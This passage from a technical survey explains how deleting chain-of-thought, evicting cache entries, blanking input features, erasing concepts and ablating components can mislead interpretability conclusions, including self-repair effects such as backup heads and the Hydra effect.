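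The experiment used eight open-weight models on tasks of two to eight turns. Each model ran under three conditions: all its reasoning kept, the reasoning from every earlier turn deleted, or the reasoning from only the first 40% of turns deleted. Three runs of each combination of model and condition gave 72 experimental cells. The models could always see their past actions, the results of those actions and their reasoning in the current turn. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

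| Model | All reasoning kept | First 40% of turns deleted | All earlier turns deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 14.7% | 0.5% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 23.8% | 27.8% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3% | 15.4% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4% | 36.2% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4% | 35.4% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 39.2% | 40.5% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 3.1% | 4.9% |

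Model size predicted the effect poorly. Deleting all earlier reasoning made almost no difference to two of the three 32-billion-parameter models, but the third, Baichuan-M2-32B, went from completing half of its tasks to almost none.

Qwen3-8B had a similar success rate after the deletion but made more tool calls. On one task it needed one extra call, while on another it made 410 calls instead of six and still succeeded. Li and colleagues conclude that the model was deriving the deleted steps again. The extra calls are consistent with this explanation, but they don't show that the model reconstructed the same reasoning.

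R1-Distill-14B often got stuck in a loop. When the first 40% of turns were affected, the share of sessions in which it repeated an identical call rose from 16.8% to 66.4%, and in one session it issued the same file-listing command 418 times. Its success rate rose slightly, but it failed at least 95% of the time under every condition. Baichuan-M2-32B tended to fail by stopping early. On a task that it had previously solved in four calls, it stopped after one.

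Li and colleagues suggest that the earlier reasoning had mainly helped the failing models keep track of what they were doing, rather than storing facts for them. The facts were often still available in the intact record of actions and results. These models may also have been unused to a history with the reasoning missing.

It is mostly unclear whether the models whose success barely changed derived the reasoning again or never needed it. In a separate test, Li and colleagues deleted 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of Qwen3-32B's earlier reasoning, and its success rate stayed between 53% and 56.5%. They note that either explanation fits this result, and that distinguishing between them would require comparing what the model did in matched sessions.

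### Values that a model keeps restating

A model that reasons at length often repeats the values it is still using, so a deletion may remove only one of several copies. *Random Attention* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that evicting entries from the KV cache did surprisingly little harm because of this repetition. Most eviction methods try to predict which entries the model will need, but Wang and colleagues kept the whole prompt and evicted other entries at random, leaving roughly a quarter to a third of the usual cache.

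Random eviction did about as well as the best of the more selective methods. On one set of maths problems, Qwen3-4B scored 87.4% with random eviction, compared with 86.4% for the best other method and 93.9% with the full cache. Across the three models and five sets of problems in the main comparison, random eviction lowered scores by between 1.2 and 8 percentage points relative to the full cache.

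Information can survive random eviction partly because each attention head stores its own version of every token, and eviction rarely discards all of them. Wang and colleagues inserted a made-up fact into a chain of thought and controlled which of Qwen3-4B's eight groups of stored keys and values kept it. The model could report the fact 3% of the time when only the best single group kept it, 60% with the best pair and 99% with all eight.

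If a deleted value is restated elsewhere in the text, the model can read it there without deriving it again. Even when every copy is gone, the model may still be able to recalculate the value from the question. The accuracy figures don't show how often each of these happened, and some of the remaining entries may also have held traces of the evicted text.

The question itself is much harder to do without, since it usually appears only once and contains the premises. When Wang and colleagues allowed random eviction to discard parts of the prompt as well, Qwen3-4B's score on the same maths problems fell from 87.4% to 45.9%. They also tested a passcode that appeared once, long before the model had to report it. After random eviction, the model had no stored copy and could only guess, and it never got the passcode right. A method that tends to keep entries unlike the rest of the cache preserved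 the passcode 84% of the time.

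## Blanking input features and erasing concepts

Researchers can test whether a model relies on a sentence in its chain of thought by deleting that sentence. They run similar tests by blanking part of the input, such as a patch of a photo, or by erasing a concept, such as gender or part of speech, from the vectors inside a network. A large change in the output suggests that the model used what they deleted, and no change suggests that it didn't, but either conclusion can be wrong.

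Blanking a feature can make it look less important or more important than it was. If the rest of the input carries the same information, the output may hardly change, so the feature's importance is underestimated. For example, a network that can recognise a dog by its face or its paws may still give the right answer when one of them is covered. Importance can also be overestimated, because most networks need a value in every position and the researcher has to replace the deleted feature with a filler. An unusual or misleading filler can change the output by itself.

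### Black squares and crossword puzzles

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied how fillers affect ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. When they blacked out random patches of a photo of a flatworm, the network classified it as a crossword puzzle. With half of each photo blacked out, its predictions across many photos shifted towards a few classes such as mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons. Even with a quarter blacked out, most of its predictions had little to do with the photo.

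This also makes tools that explain a network's answers by covering parts of the image less reliable. LIME, a popular one, switches regions off and on and scores each by its effect on the answer. Jain and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50 with eight different filler colours. The regions it picked out agreed across colours barely more than random choices would have, and covering the regions it rated most important changed the network's answers about as fast as covering random ones.

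A vision transformer turns each patch of an image into a separate token, so researchers can leave out tokens instead of using filler. With patches of the flatworm missing, the transformer still answered "flatworm" or at least "sea slug". But leaving out tokens doesn't fix the opposite error. The transformer often kept its answer after losing large parts of a photo, perhaps because the remaining patches showed the same animal.

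### Deleting pixels and retraining

Another remedy is to train the network on blanked images so that it learns to ignore the filler. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) call their version ROAR, for "remove and retrain", in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They used ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photos, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photo with the average colour.

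| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Complete photos | 76.7% |
| 90% of pixels replaced, no retraining | 0.5% |
| 90% of pixels replaced, retrained from scratch | 63.5% |

Retraining recovered 63 of the 76 accuracy points the network had lost. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar filler, and a tenth of the pixels was enough to identify most of the photos.

ROAR tests methods that rank pixels by importance. It deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test photo, trains five new networks and measures how far accuracy falls. Three widely used ranking methods did no better than a random ranking, although all three had seemed to work when the network wasn't retrained. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates did far better than random.

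But with retraining, the test measures how well a new network can do without the deleted features, rather than how the original network reacts to an altered input. If both networks were ideal predictors, the increase in loss would be I(Q; G | R) from the first section, which measures what the deleted part adds to the rest, not which features the original network used.

Suppose a model forecasts ice-cream sales from the average of two thermometers that always agree. On a 30-degree day, someone blanks one reading by setting it to zero. The average drops to 15 degrees and the forecast is badly wrong, because the model treats the zero as a real temperature. If they retrain the model without that thermometer, it learns to use the other one and forecasts as well as before. The deleted thermometer then appears not to matter, even though the original model relied on both equally.

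Something similar seems to happen in an artificial test that Hooker and colleagues use to argue for retraining. Only four of its 16 features carry a signal about the answer. Blanking the other 12 first soon hurt the original model's performance, but not that of retrained models. The researchers take this as proof that retraining gives the correct verdict. But all 16 features share a source of random noise. A model can use the 12 to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four, so the original model probably did depend on the 12. A retrained model can cancel the noise with whatever features remain.

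Retraining can also turn the blanks into clues, because the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels (*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, 2019). For example, if a method always deletes the outline of the bird, the network can learn to recognize the bird from the shape of the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias in ROAR scores related to how blurry an importance map is. Jain and colleagues avoided giving clues through the positions of the blanks by retraining ResNet-50 with random patches missing, which made it much less sensitive to blanks. But the result describes the retrained network, which may use different features from the original.

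### What a probe measures

Blanking works for features with a known position, but a concept such as "being a noun" can't be blanked out. To study such a concept, researchers first use labelled examples to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the network's internal vectors. They then test the probe on new examples and compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label.

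A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates,

score = w · x + b,

and bases its answer on that score. Geometrically, it divides the space with a flat boundary. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can draw curved boundaries or combine coordinates in other ways.

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information, so researchers try to erase the concept from the vectors and run the rest of the network on the edited vectors.

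### Erasing one direction at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced an erasure method called iterative nullspace projection. For a yes-or-no concept, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept. Its weights w point in the direction along which the two groups differ.
2. Flatten every vector along that direction, replacing x with x′ = x − ((w · x) / (w · w)) w. Now w · x′ = 0 for every example, so the probe gives them all the same score.
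3. Train a new linear probe on the flattened vectors. It may find another direction that still separates the groups.
4. Repeat until no linear probe beats guessing the most common label.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried to erase the difference between words with male and female associations from vectors that represent English words. They ran 35 rounds, each of which deleted one dimension. A linear classifier could tell the two groups apart perfectly before the erasure and was right 49.3% of the time afterwards, but a neural network with a single hidden layer was still right 85.0% of the time.

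Repeated rounds of projection can also destroy unrelated information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection, chosen using the group averages, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did. The single projection also disturbed the relations between other words less.

### The zero-covariance condition

The averages turn out to be all that matters for a linear reader. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced an erasure method of the same name, proves this. Let X be the vector and let Z be 1 if the concept applies and 0 if it doesn't. The condition for linear erasure is that every coordinate of X has zero covariance with Z:

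Cov(Xᵢ, Z) = E[XᵢZ] − E[Xᵢ]E[Z] = 0 for every i,

where E means the average. This holds exactly when the examples with the concept and those without it have the same average vector.

Under this condition, no linear classifier can have a lower average loss than the best constant guess, such as "60% likely" for everyone. The guarantee covers every convex loss, including squared error and the logarithmic penalty that most classifiers minimise in training. With a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a group is at least the loss it would have if every vector in the group were equal to the group's average. If both groups have the same average, the classifier gives both averages the same score, and guessing that score for everyone would do at least as well.

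LEACE meets the condition while changing the vectors as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. It first rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. It then finds the part of each vector that covaries with the concept, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. To erase 18 part-of-speech categories, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. Iterative nullspace projection deleted 360 in 20 rounds, and a linear probe could still predict the part of speech better than guessing.

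### A concept no linear eraser would touch

The guarantee for linear readers can hold even when the vectors reveal the concept completely. Suppose a vector has two coordinates, each 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The concept applies when the two coordinates are equal. This is a version of the XOR pattern, named after the logical operation "exclusive or".

| x₁ | x₂ | Concept |
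| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | Yes |
| −1 | −1 | Yes |
| 1 | −1 | No |
| −1 | 1 | No |

The average vector is (0, 0) for both "yes" and "no", so the covariance between the vectors and the labels is already zero and LEACE would leave the vectors unchanged. A linear probe trained in the usual way would give every example a probability of 50%. But a classifier that multiplies the two coordinates would label every example correctly, because the product is 1 for every "yes" and −1 for every "no".

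The guarantee of "no better than guessing" applies to convex losses, not to the number of right answers. In the example, a classifier can use a straight line to separate the corner (1, 1) from the other three and label only that corner "yes". It then gets three of the four combinations right, while a constant guess gets two.

When a probe fails to find information, the information may still be present in a form that the probe can't detect. *Amnesic Probing* goes too far in assuming that a network can't use a property if a probe for it does no better than chance. That would be roughly true if only a linear step remained before the output, but if more layers follow, they can combine coordinates in ways that a linear probe can't.

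### Recovery after linear erasure

Real vectors often contain such nonlinear traces. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used LEACE to erase attributes from vectors that four image models had computed from photos of celebrities, then tried to recover those attributes. On the data used to fit the eraser, a linear probe had an AUC of exactly 0.5, but LEACE guarantees this, so it isn't evidence about other data. On new photos, linear probes reached AUCs of 0.538 to 0.554, and small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903.

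He and colleagues also examined 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The hospital might want to share vectors that help others detect a collapsed lung without revealing which patients had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. After LEACE, an attacker who knew the diagnosis and compared only patients who shared it could still predict the tube from the vectors with an AUC of 0.771. A test across all patients had suggested that the vectors revealed nothing beyond the diagnosis, because they gave an AUC of 0.804, while the diagnosis alone gave 0.886.

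Some of this leak can come from the erasure itself. Suppose a score is 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for everyone else. In these data, 88% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without, so the average scores are 0.88 and 0.11. Linear erasure has to make these averages equal. If it does so by lowering the score of every patient with a tube by 0.77, a patient with a collapsed lung scores 0.23 with a tube and 1 without. Someone who knows the diagnosis can then tell from the new score whether the patient has a tube, even though the original score would have told them nothing beyond the diagnosis.

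Real vectors have many more dimensions, but He and colleagues prove that the conflict remains. If the concept and the task are associated, and the vectors still help a linear reader with the task, then erasing the concept's linear trace overall must leave a linear trace within at least one task group. They therefore tried erasing the tube separately within each diagnosis. This leaked about as much to the attacker who knew the diagnosis (AUC 0.767), but did much less harm to linear detection of collapsed lungs, which had an AUC of 0.907 originally, 0.731 after ordinary LEACE and 0.865 after the new version.

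### Erasure against nonlinear readers

Full erasure would make the vectors statistically independent of the concept, so nothing could predict the concept better with them than without them. Several methods aim for this. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that the concept became steadily harder to recover as its method kept fewer dimensions, but deleting dimensions can also destroy other information.

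Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested earlier concept-erasure methods on vectors from BERT, a language model they had first trained further on each task. After the best earlier method was applied, nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender from biographies 14 percentage points better than chance, and race from two sets of social media posts 12 and 13 points better than chance.

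Their own method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks to reduce a measure of dependence that also captures nonlinear relations. After erasure, the best of their nonlinear classifiers performed close to chance. The loss in task accuracy depended on the model and the data. With vectors from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and occupation labels available during erasure, Obliviator erased gender from the biographies with only a mild loss in predicting occupation. The trade-off got worse when the data used for erasure were skewed, for example when 80% of the happy posts were in one dialect.

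These results are much stronger evidence than a failed linear probe, but they come from a finite set of classifiers and examples. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes the guarantees of earlier nonlinear methods as limited. *LEACE* conjectures that nobody can stop every nonlinear classifier from detecting a concept without damaging the vectors, unless they know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the vectors could contain the concept in encrypted form, and an eraser that can't decrypt it couldn't identify what to delete.

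### Erasing a concept without labels

All these methods need to know which examples have the concept, but an organisation trying to make a model fairer may not have its users' gender or nationality on file. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, replaced the labels with what people wrote about themselves. They used answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and had models predict which ones other users would find helpful. To erase personal traits, they deleted the 50 directions in the answers' vectors that covaried most with the vectors of the writers' "About Me" texts.

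The classifier recognised helpful answers by authors from some countries more often than those by authors from others. On Stack Overflow, the site for programmers, this gap averaged 11.5 points across three models. Deleting 50 random directions lowered it to 10.8, erasing with country labels to 3.4, and erasing with the profile texts to 2.0. The profile method lowered accuracy from 67.4% to 65.1%, a larger loss than the label method caused. On the site about the English language, neither method reduced the gap by as much as one point.

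A profile can mention a city, an employer and a native language, which may be why it sometimes worked better than a single label. The method using profiles also deleted more directions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. A smaller gap doesn't mean the country is gone from the vectors, because the method relies on covariance and can miss nonlinear traces like the XOR pattern.

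### Information that is present but unused

*Amnesic Probing* used iterative nullspace projection to erase grammatical properties from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, then measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Removing any directions from the vectors can reduce accuracy, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

| Property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Dimensions deleted | Words right, random deletion | Words right, property erased |
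| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |

Without any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, partly because its input included the word it had to predict. Erasing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy far more than random deletion did, so BERT apparently used that information. A probe could also detect where phrases start, but erasing that information didn't lower accuracy, so BERT didn't seem to need it at that point.

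The row for grammatical relations shows why the random comparison is necessary. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but deleting 738 random dimensions reduced it to 12.3%, so most of the fall would have occurred with random deletion too. The researchers also gave the erased property back to the model as an extra input and retrained the output layer. This fully restored accuracy for parts of speech but raised it only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had also destroyed other information.

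The results also depend on the task. When the researchers hid the word from BERT and it had to rely on context, erasing information about where phrases start or end lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, slightly more than random deletion did. Erasing part-of-speech information also lowered accuracy, from 78% to 4% on conjunctions but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Knowing the part of speech narrows the candidates much more for conjunctions, because there are few of them and thousands of nouns.

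A more precise erasure method can change the conclusion about where a network uses a property. With iterative nullspace projection, erasing part-of-speech information had its largest effect in BERT's sixth layer. When *LEACE* repeated the experiment with its own method, the effect was small until the eighth layer and largest in the eleventh. The older method had deleted about 20 times as many dimensions, so much of its effect may have come from removing other information.

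*LEACE* also erased part-of-speech information from every layer of larger language models, working from the first layer to the last because each erasure changes the vectors that later layers receive. In LLaMA-7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random deletion left it at 0.69. An older eraser raised it to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 obtained by predicting from token frequencies alone. Someone who used only the older eraser would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

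Erasing a property from a single layer can fail because later layers may restore it. *Amnesic Probing* erased parts of speech from one BERT layer at a time, then trained new probes on the layers after it. When the erasure was in one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, the later probes lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. The erasure had removed only the information that a linear probe could read, so later layers could still recover the part of speech from the word's identity. For example, "table" is probably a noun.

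## Self-repair after a component is ablated

Later layers can also make up for the loss of a whole component, such as an attention head. Because of this self-repair, a component can look unimportant when researchers ablate it to learn what it does.

### The residual stream

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a token's list of numbers. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on one token at a time and contain thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the stream, then adds its own fixed pattern, scaled by that number.

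After the last layer, the stream at the final token is

r = e + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ,

where e is the token's starting list and each c is the output of one attention head or MLP layer. To score a possible next token, the model divides r by a scale factor S, which measures the typical size of the numbers in r, and multiplies the result by a list u that belongs to that token. Leaving aside some constants,

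logit = (r · u) / S.

Because r is a sum, the logit is also a sum, with one term for each component. The term (cᵢ · u) / S is the direct effect of component i. For example, if the logit for "Mary" is 10, one head might contribute 0.5 and another −0.3.

### What to put in a component's place

The sum still includes a term for an ablated component, so researchers must choose a value to replace the component's output. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on a different prompt.

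Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, point out that zero is an arbitrary value. If a head adds roughly the same amount on every prompt, later components may depend on that amount, and zero ablation removes it along with the information the head carries. Mean ablation keeps the constant part and deletes only what varies between prompts. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) used both methods to cut models down to the parts needed for one task, and zero ablation required keeping more components to maintain good performance. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also tests replacing a component's output with a constant chosen by optimisation.

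Resample ablation inserts an output that the component produces on another prompt, but this also brings in information from that prompt, so researchers average over many replacements.

### Measuring self-repair

The total effect of an ablation is the change in the output when everything after the ablated component can react. One would expect it to be at least as large as the lost direct effect, because later components also lose information they might need. In practice it is often smaller. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the gap as

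self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated component's direct effect.

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Its direct effect has changed by about −0.5, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the logit had fallen by 0.7 instead, the result would be −0.2. Rushing and Nanda don't count this as self-repair, because later components worked worse without the head. If the logit had risen by 0.1, self-repair would be 0.6, which is more than the head's original direct effect.

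### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Wang and colleagues came across the effect while studying how GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, predicts the next word after text such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. On average, the logit for the right name exceeded the logit for the wrong one by 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable.

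They traced the behaviour to 26 heads. Three of these, the name movers, do most of the final step by attending to "Mary" and copying it to the output. To check whether they had missed any similar heads, the researchers ablated all three together, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This deleted the information about which name to give.

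Ablating the name movers reduced the model's lead for the right name by only 5%, because other heads were now copying the name. Wang and colleagues called the eight with the largest effects "backup name movers". Four of the eight had already behaved much like name movers before the ablation, though with little effect on the answer, and two others had paid equal attention to both names. Two heads already known to lower the right name's score did so less after the ablation, and one even began to raise it.

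Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the handover in more detail with a somewhat different setup. Ablating the name movers reduced the lead from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct effect of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The researchers then repeated the ablation while forcing the backup heads to produce the same output as in the intact model. The lead fell by a further 0.57, so the backup heads had been helping to maintain it. This drop was smaller than the 1.11 rise in the backup heads' direct effect, perhaps because other components also offset part of the loss.

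### The Hydra effect

The backup heads were found in one small model with one kind of sentence, so the behaviour might not have been general. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for it in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is "baseball". For each prompt, they ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn, replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts, and measured how this changed each remaining layer's direct effect on the model's preferred answer.

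When McGrath and colleagues ablated an important attention layer, a later attention layer's direct effect increased, while most of the other attention layers hardly changed. In one example, after they ablated layer 18, layer 20 took over part of its role. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. Some late MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's logit also lowered it less after the ablation.

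These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit on average. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the lost direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in the response. Attention layers contributed much of the repair after early ablations, but almost all of it came from the MLP layers after ablations at layer 23.

The layers near the start and the end behaved differently. Early layers had almost no direct effect, so there was little to replace. Ablating them still did a lot of damage because later layers relied on their output. The last layers had few layers after them that could respond to the ablation.

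### Single heads on ordinary text

Because ablating a whole layer is a drastic change and factual prompts are a narrow test, Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text. In Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, they resample-ablated one head at a time on a million tokens from the model's training data. They ran similar tests on other models, including GPT-2 and Llama-7B.

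Self-repair occurred in many of the later heads in all of these models, but it was incomplete. On average, ablating a head that had contributed to the right answer still caused a small but noticeable loss. Because a head usually matters for only a few tokens, Rushing and Nanda also checked the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, and found self-repair there too.

For two heads in Pythia-410M that seemed to be repaired on average, the response to ablation varied enormously from one token to the next. Later components sometimes replaced almost none of the head's contribution and sometimes more than all of it, so that the model predicted the right token more strongly than before. For some other heads, the size of the direct effect barely predicted how much the ablation would change the logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear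 explanation, and described two mechanisms that contribute to it on ordinary text. An earlier study had found another mechanism in the two heads that lower the score of the right name.

### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what one of those two heads does. The head, in the layer numbered 10, mainly keeps GPT-2 Small from repeating words. After the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. The head detects this prediction, attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more probable. The researchers estimate that this mechanism accounts for at least 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text.

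In the sentence about the drink, "Mary" also appears earlier in the text, so the head suppresses it even though it is the right answer, but not enough to change the model's choice. When researchers ablate the name movers, the prediction of "Mary" gets weaker, so the head suppresses it less, which restores some of the lost logit. McDougall and colleagues found that the two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair in this task.

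The name movers' output makes backup name movers attend less to "Mary". Without that output, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it. The signal they respond to is still unclear. When McDougall and colleagues removed only the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit for "Mary", most backup heads barely changed, so they must depend on something else in that output.

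### Erasure neurons

Neurons in MLP layers can also counteract earlier components. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3, although the head's direct effect was 1.0. The difference of 0.7 is the self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call such neurons erasure neurons.

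Researchers looked for erasure neurons in the final MLP layer of several models by ablating an attention head just before it or slightly earlier. A few neurons often did a large share of the repair. In Llama-7B, where the layer has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that contributed most to the repair replaced at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. In three smaller models, the neurons that repaired most had typically lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation, as an erasure neuron would.

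Self-repair would be hard to prevent by switching off a fixed set of neurons, because different neurons respond to different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most active for more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons also changed slightly, but their changes largely cancelled out.

Some kind of erasure seems to be common even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, mostly in the first two thirds of the network. When the researchers strengthened or weakened a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. GPT-2 shows self-repair but not this pattern, so the pattern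 can't be the only cause of self-repair.

### Normalization

Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair where no later component could have caused it. In Pythia models, the attention heads and MLP layer of each block run in parallel, so the only step after the last layer's heads is normalization, the division by S that keeps the numbers in the stream at a consistent size.

An ablation usually makes the stream smaller. Components that favour the same token tend to add similar numbers, so taking one away shrinks the total, and output from an unrelated prompt is unlikely to make up the difference. The new scale factor S′ is then smaller than S, and dividing by a smaller number makes every remaining contribution larger. For a head in the last layer of such a model, the new logit is (S/S′) × (logit + ΔDE), so the change is

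Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

Suppose the logit is 10, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the head had a direct effect of 0.5. Then

Δlogit = 0.02 × 10 + 1.02 × (−0.5) = 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31.

The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, a self-repair of 0.19, although no other head or neuron has changed. A 2% shift matters because it applies to the whole logit, which is much larger than one head's contribution.

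But the right token's recovered logit overstates this repair when there is a close competitor, because normalization raises the competitor's logit too. Suppose another token has a logit of 8 and the head had no effect on it. Normalization raises that logit to 8.16. The right token's lead was 2 before the ablation and is now 9.69 − 8.16 = 1.53. Without rescaling it would have been 1.5, so normalization has restored only 0.03 of the 0.5 lost. It restores more of the lead over tokens with much lower logits.

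One last-layer head of Pythia-160M was tested on the tokens where its direct effect was greatest. The ratio was above 1 for 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing to it. The choice of what replaces a head's output can therefore create some of the self-repair that a researcher measures.

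Across several models, normalization offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because they had to limit each token's share to between 0% and 100% to get a usable average. Normalization doesn't explain most of the backup name movers' growth in importance, however. When Gong and colleagues kept the scale factors at their original values, that growth was still about 80% as large.

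### How much each mechanism contributes

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided the repair on a single task into parts that add up to the total. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John, and zero-ablated the heads that retrieve the right name. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, ablating the ten most important of these heads triggered a repair of 0.97 logits. Weaker copy suppression contributed 0.32, changes in all the other heads and MLP layers 0.51, and normalization 0.14. Erasure neurons would fall within the 0.51, because the heads that suppress copying are the only components the method counts separately.

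They then compared six Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. Ablating ten heads removes more direct effect from some models than from others, so they measured each model's recovery at the point where it had lost 0.5 logits of direct effect. The smallest model recovered about 0.55 logits, which left the right name slightly further ahead than before the ablation. The largest recovered only about 0.12.

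Part of the reason is that the largest model had less copy suppression to relax. In the intact 410-million-parameter model, suppression lowered the right name's lead by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the 12-billion-parameter model. The other heads also restored less of the lead in the larger models, but they still responded. In a further test, Gupta and colleagues ablated enough to lower the lead by roughly 0.8 logits, then froze the heads that had been restoring it. The table shows four of the six models. A negative loss means the lead grew.

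| Model | Direct effect lost | Lead lost, nothing frozen | Lead lost, backup heads frozen | Lead lost, copy suppression frozen too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, freezing both groups of heads restored nearly all of the loss, so these heads had done almost all of the repair. In the largest, freezing them raised the loss from 0.58 to 1.02, more than the ablated heads had contributed directly. The frozen heads had therefore helped, but other parts of the network had been making the damage worse.

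Size alone doesn't determine how much a model repairs itself. Pythia-6.9B recovered about a third of its loss in the same test, while McGrath and colleagues reported about 70% for the middle layers of a Chinchilla model of similar size. The studies used different tasks and ablations, and McGrath and colleagues switched off whole layers.

Self-repair can also occur when a component is degraded but still present. Companies often store a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. When Gupta and colleagues very crudely reduced the precision of ten heads' weights in Pythia-410M, the heads' direct effect fell by 1.70 logits, but the correct name's lead fell by only 0.54.

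### Robustness that nobody trained for

Nobody trained these models to keep working after a researcher replaces a head's output. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some of a network's internal numbers to zero so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Backup heads would help a network trained this way. But Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still showed the Hydra effect, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair. McDougall and colleagues also found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout.

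McGrath and colleagues also conjecture that training might occasionally break a component by accident, which would favor networks that can function without it. They had no direct evidence for this.

Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models had learned to repair themselves, but they came to doubt it because normalization's contribution appears to be a side effect of arithmetic that serves another purpose. They suggest that some of the remaining repair may also be a side effect, because each layer may simply improve on the prediction so far. If a head that normally supplies the name is missing, the prediction still lacks the name, and a later head with the same ability can add it. Consistent with this, the backup name movers also copy names in some ordinary text when nothing has been ablated. But some important kinds of head, including those that continue a repeated sequence, don't seem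 to have such replacements. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu go further in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), arguing that what looks like repair is a balance already present in the intact model.

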